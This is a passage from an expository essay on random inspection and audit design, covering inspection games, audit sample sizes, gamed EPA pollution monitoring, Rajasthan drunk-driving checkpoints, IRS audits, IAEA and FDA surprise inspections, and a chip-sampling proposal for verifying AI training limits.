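Suppose the inspector can make one visit in twelve months, and a firm wants to commit a single violation, with the same gain of 10 and penalty of 90. If she picks the month at random, with each month equally likely, the firm can wait for her visit and then cheat safely in a later month. This works unless she comes in December, so the firm gains 9.2 on average.

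Von Stengel's solution gives each of the first eleven months a probability of 1/21 and December the remaining 10/21. A firm that cheats in January gains an average of (20 × 10 − 90)/21, or about 5.2. A firm that waits to cheat until after the visit gains the same average, 10 × 11/21, and no other plan does better. If the inspector hasn't come by December, the waiting firm knows she will come that month, so it obeys.

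The firm still gains because it knows after a visit that the danger is over. The inspector could instead give each month an independent 1-in-12 chance of a visit, which also averages one visit a year. The firm would then gain only 1.7 from cheating once. But she would need the budget for two or more visits in some years, and in about a third of years she would make none.

Von Stengel extended Dresher's game to several violations with different rewards. One of his examples is a series of thefts of nuclear material, where the most valuable theft is the one that gives the thief enough for a bomb. As long as the penalty is the same multiple of the reward for every violation, the inspector's best schedule doesn't depend on how many violations the other side plans or what each is worth. She can therefore follow it without knowing whether earlier thefts succeeded. If she can commit to the schedule,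 and both sides would rather have no violation than a detected one, the other side obeys for as long as she has visits left.

### How many items to check

Inspectors who can't check everything also have to decide how much to check. If 1% of a company's invoices are false and an auditor checks 300 at random, the chance that she sees none of the false ones is at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. As with the ballot audits, this calculation requires that nobody can alter the records after learning the sample. The total number of invoices hardly matters, so 300 checks work about as well for ten million invoices as for thirty thousand. If only 0.1% are false, the auditor needs about 3,000 checks for the same assurance.

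This bound holds wherever the company places the false invoices, but the company can choose how many to write. If it puts all the stolen money into one invoice out of 10,000, a random check of 300 invoices will miss it 97% of the time.

Auditors often sample dollars instead of invoices. They number every dollar in the accounts, pick 300 at random, and check the invoices that contain them. If a single false invoice accounts for 1% of the money, the chance of missing it is about 5%.

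The auditor must also recognize a false invoice when she sees it. If 1% of invoices are false and she has a 50% chance of recognizing each one, she will find none in 300 checks 22% of the time. If her chance of recognizing each one is 5%, she will find none 86% of the time.

### Pollution on the days nobody measures

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses ground monitors to judge whether counties meet its limits on airborne particles. To save money, it lets many monitors run only one day in six, on dates it publishes before the year begins. This schedule guards well against accidental bias because the monitored day moves through the whole week every 42 days. But it gives no protection against people who look up the dates and pollute less on those days.

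Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite images to compare the air on monitored days with the air on the five unmonitored days between readings. Near 1,193 monitoring sites between 2001 and 2013, particle pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, a gap about as large as the difference between weekdays and weekends.

Other explanations for the gap don't fit the evidence well. At 490 places where a monitor closed, the gap disappeared afterward, even though the calendar continued. Zou found no gap near monitors that ran every day, or near monitors that followed the same calendar but measured pollutants that have no legal limit.

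The gap was over 7% after months when a county's particle level exceeded the annual limit, and close to zero after months of clean air. Zou thinks factories are unlikely to have organized this by themselves, because they rarely see the previous month's readings. Local governments do see them, and they face penalties if their county fails to meet the limit. On monitored days, cities were 10% more likely to issue public pollution warnings asking people to drive less and save energy. That increase amounts to only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so it can explain just part of the gap.

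At sites monitored every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and could have been due to chance. Zou suggests that doubling the frequency might greatly reduce the problem, though he also found signs of gaming at some of these sites.

The EPA chose a fixed cycle partly because random dates would be more expensive to administer. Random dates would help only if people with something to hide didn't learn them in advance, and keeping them secret is difficult when local agencies run the monitors. These agencies may also be able to avoid a bad reading by switching a monitor off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 US monitors for strategic shutdowns and found suspicious clusters in 14 metropolitan areas.

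### Fixed and moving checkpoints

*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that compared predictable and unpredictable enforcement against drunk driving at 223 police stations in Rajasthan, India, in 2010 and 2011. Each police chief named the three best places in the area to catch drunk drivers. The researchers then randomly assigned some stations to hold all their checkpoints at the best place, others to move them among the three places on random days, and others to hold none.

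Night accidents fell by 17% and night deaths by 25% across all stations with checkpoints during the campaign and the 90 days after it. Most of the improvement came from stations that moved their checkpoints, where night accidents fell by 35% and night deaths by 36%. Fixed checkpoints had much smaller effects, which were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The difference between the two methods was statistically significant for accidents but not for deaths.

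Drivers seem to have learned where the fixed checkpoints were. The more often police held them, the fewer drunk drivers they caught per night. Stations that moved their checkpoints among three places saw no such decline, although two of those places were expected to catch fewer drunk drivers.

Concentrating checkpoints in one place still had some effect on drunk driving elsewhere. In the week after the campaign, police held one checkpoint at the second-best place in each area. Stations that had never checked there before caught 32% fewer drunk drivers than control stations, perhaps because drivers who had met police on one road assumed that other roads were risky too. The effect lasted only about 39 days. Stations with moving checkpoints caught 63% fewer drunk drivers than control stations.

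Banerjee and colleagues then fitted a model of how drivers learn and used it to simulate other campaigns. For drivers in Rajasthan, who had almost never met a checkpoint, the model favored a 100-day campaign that would convince them police were checking every road. If drivers had already known the campaign's intensity and length, the best plan would have been 20 days with 90% of the checkpoints on the most popular road. These results depend on the model, and nobody has tested the 20-day plan in practice. But they suggest that random enforcement can take a long time to work when people have to learn from experience how likely they are to be checked.

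### What a visit does

Random visits can also improve behavior at the places inspectors choose. From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine 2012), testimony to a congressional subcommittee, describes a study of these inspections by Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson. They compared 409 inspected firms with 409 similar firms that had been eligible but not chosen. Inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs, and the decline lasted at least five years. The researchers found no loss of jobs or sales.

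Random selection made this comparison possible. Regulators often inspect firms because of a recent accident or complaint, and injury rates tend to fall after a bad year even without an inspection. The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims rather than the firms' own logs, because inspectors often make firms keep more complete records, which can look like a rise in injuries.

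However, the study measures what happens after an inspection, so it doesn't directly test whether the threat of one deters violations. Levine says the method can't measure how that threat affects other workplaces. If the threat also made uninspected firms safer, the comparison understates the program's benefit. But the inspected firms may have improved mainly because inspectors pointed out hazards, in which case the study provides little evidence about firms that break the rules on purpose.

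### Audits that find nothing

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a random sample of taxpayers to estimate how much income people fail to report. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) covers 105,167 of these audits for the tax years 2006 to 2013. Auditors found that people in most income groups had left out 4% to 5% of their true income, while the richest 0.01% had left out only 0.6%.

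Random audits seem to miss much of the offshore evasion by the richest taxpayers. Guyton and colleagues looked at people who later joined a program for confessing to hidden offshore accounts. Random audits had earlier checked whether 98 of them had reported their foreign accounts, and flagged fewer than five. The sample is small, and it leaves out people who stopped evading because an audit had caught them. But the full set of random audits also found offshore evasion among far fewer of the richest 0.01% than the nearly 7% who later appeared on lists of likely evaders.

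Targeted audits also suggest that random audits missed unpaid tax among the richest taxpayers. On average, the IRS audited 17% of the richest 0.01% each year, mostly people it suspected, and found $967 million a year in additional tax. Even if everyone it didn't audit was honest, the group had left 1.2% of its tax unpaid, whereas the random audits had implied less than 0.05%.

Random audits of individuals also tended to miss unreported income in private businesses, because auditors who examined an owner's personal return usually didn't examine the business itself. When the IRS randomly audited a small number of S corporations, a common type of private company whose owners pay the tax on its profits, it found that the companies had left out about 20% of their net income.

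Guyton and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which taxpayers can pay a fixed cost to make evasion harder to detect. This appeals mainly to the rich, as an example shows. Suppose a small evader gains 10 and pays 90 if caught, while a large one gains 100 and pays 900. Either can pay 20 to reduce the chance that an audit finds the evasion from 100% to 5%. The table shows the average gain, rounded.

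| Evader | Audit rate | Evades openly | Evades and hides it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 1% | 9 | −10 |
| Small | 17% | −7 | −11 |
| Large | 1% | 90 | 80 |
| Large | 17% | −70 | 72 |

Raising the audit rate from 1% to 17% makes the small evader honest. The large evader switches from open to hidden evasion, and the tax authority then finds less than before. Auditing him every year wouldn't help, because he would still gain 30 from hidden evasion.

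Guyton and colleagues attribute the problem to the audit procedures of that period, not necessarily to random audits themselves. Better information can make the same audits more effective. In 2014, for example, the IRS began receiving information about Americans' foreign accounts from third parties, so auditors no longer had to rely on what the taxpayer told them.

### Arriving without warning

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from civilian plants to weapons. Its standard agreements allow it to make some routine inspections without notice, using random sampling. At some fuel plants, it makes random inspections at short notice. The operator records each delivery and shipment in a secure electronic mailbox and keeps the items on site for an agreed time. Inspectors arrive on random dates, with little warning, and compare the items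 with the records. The operator has to commit to its records before it knows whether anyone will check them, like the contractor in Freivalds's check of a matrix product.

Suppose a plant holds 200 fuel assemblies (bundles of uranium rods), and a diverter has replaced five with dummies. Inspectors who check 26 at random will find at least one dummy about half the time, and those who check 74 will find one about 90% of the time. The diverter could instead take a tenth of the uranium from each of 50 assemblies. Even 26 checks would almost certainly include an altered assembly, but the inspectors would have to measure accurately enough to notice the missing tenth.

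In May 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that it would make more unannounced inspections of foreign factories that produce food and medicines for Americans, expanding a pilot program in India and China. It often inspected American factories without notice, while foreign ones often had weeks to prepare. Even so, the FDA said it had found serious problems more than twice as often abroad, and foreign factories may have fixed or hidden others before the inspectors arrived.

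Unannounced inspections aren't necessarily random. The FDA chooses many sites by estimated risk, so a factory that works out it ranks low may not worry about a surprise visit. Adding some random visits to low-risk sites would reduce this weakness, which airline passenger profiling shares. Inspections abroad are also harder to keep secret, because a visa application or the hiring of an interpreter can reveal a visit in advance.

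Some proposals for verifying international agreements on AI also use random sampling. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to enforce limits on large training runs, the long computations that produce AI models. Specialized chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they were training. Inspectors would pick chips at random and ask the owner to show that the records came from a permitted run. If a forbidden run used 10,000 of a country's million chips, checking 300 would miss it about 5% of the time. This calculation assumes that the country has registered all its chips and that owners can't forge the records. Inspectors must also be able to tell a forbidden run from a permitted one. If checking a chip used in the forbidden run exposed it only one time in twenty, inspectors would need to check about 6,000 chips to keep the chance of missing the run at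 5%.
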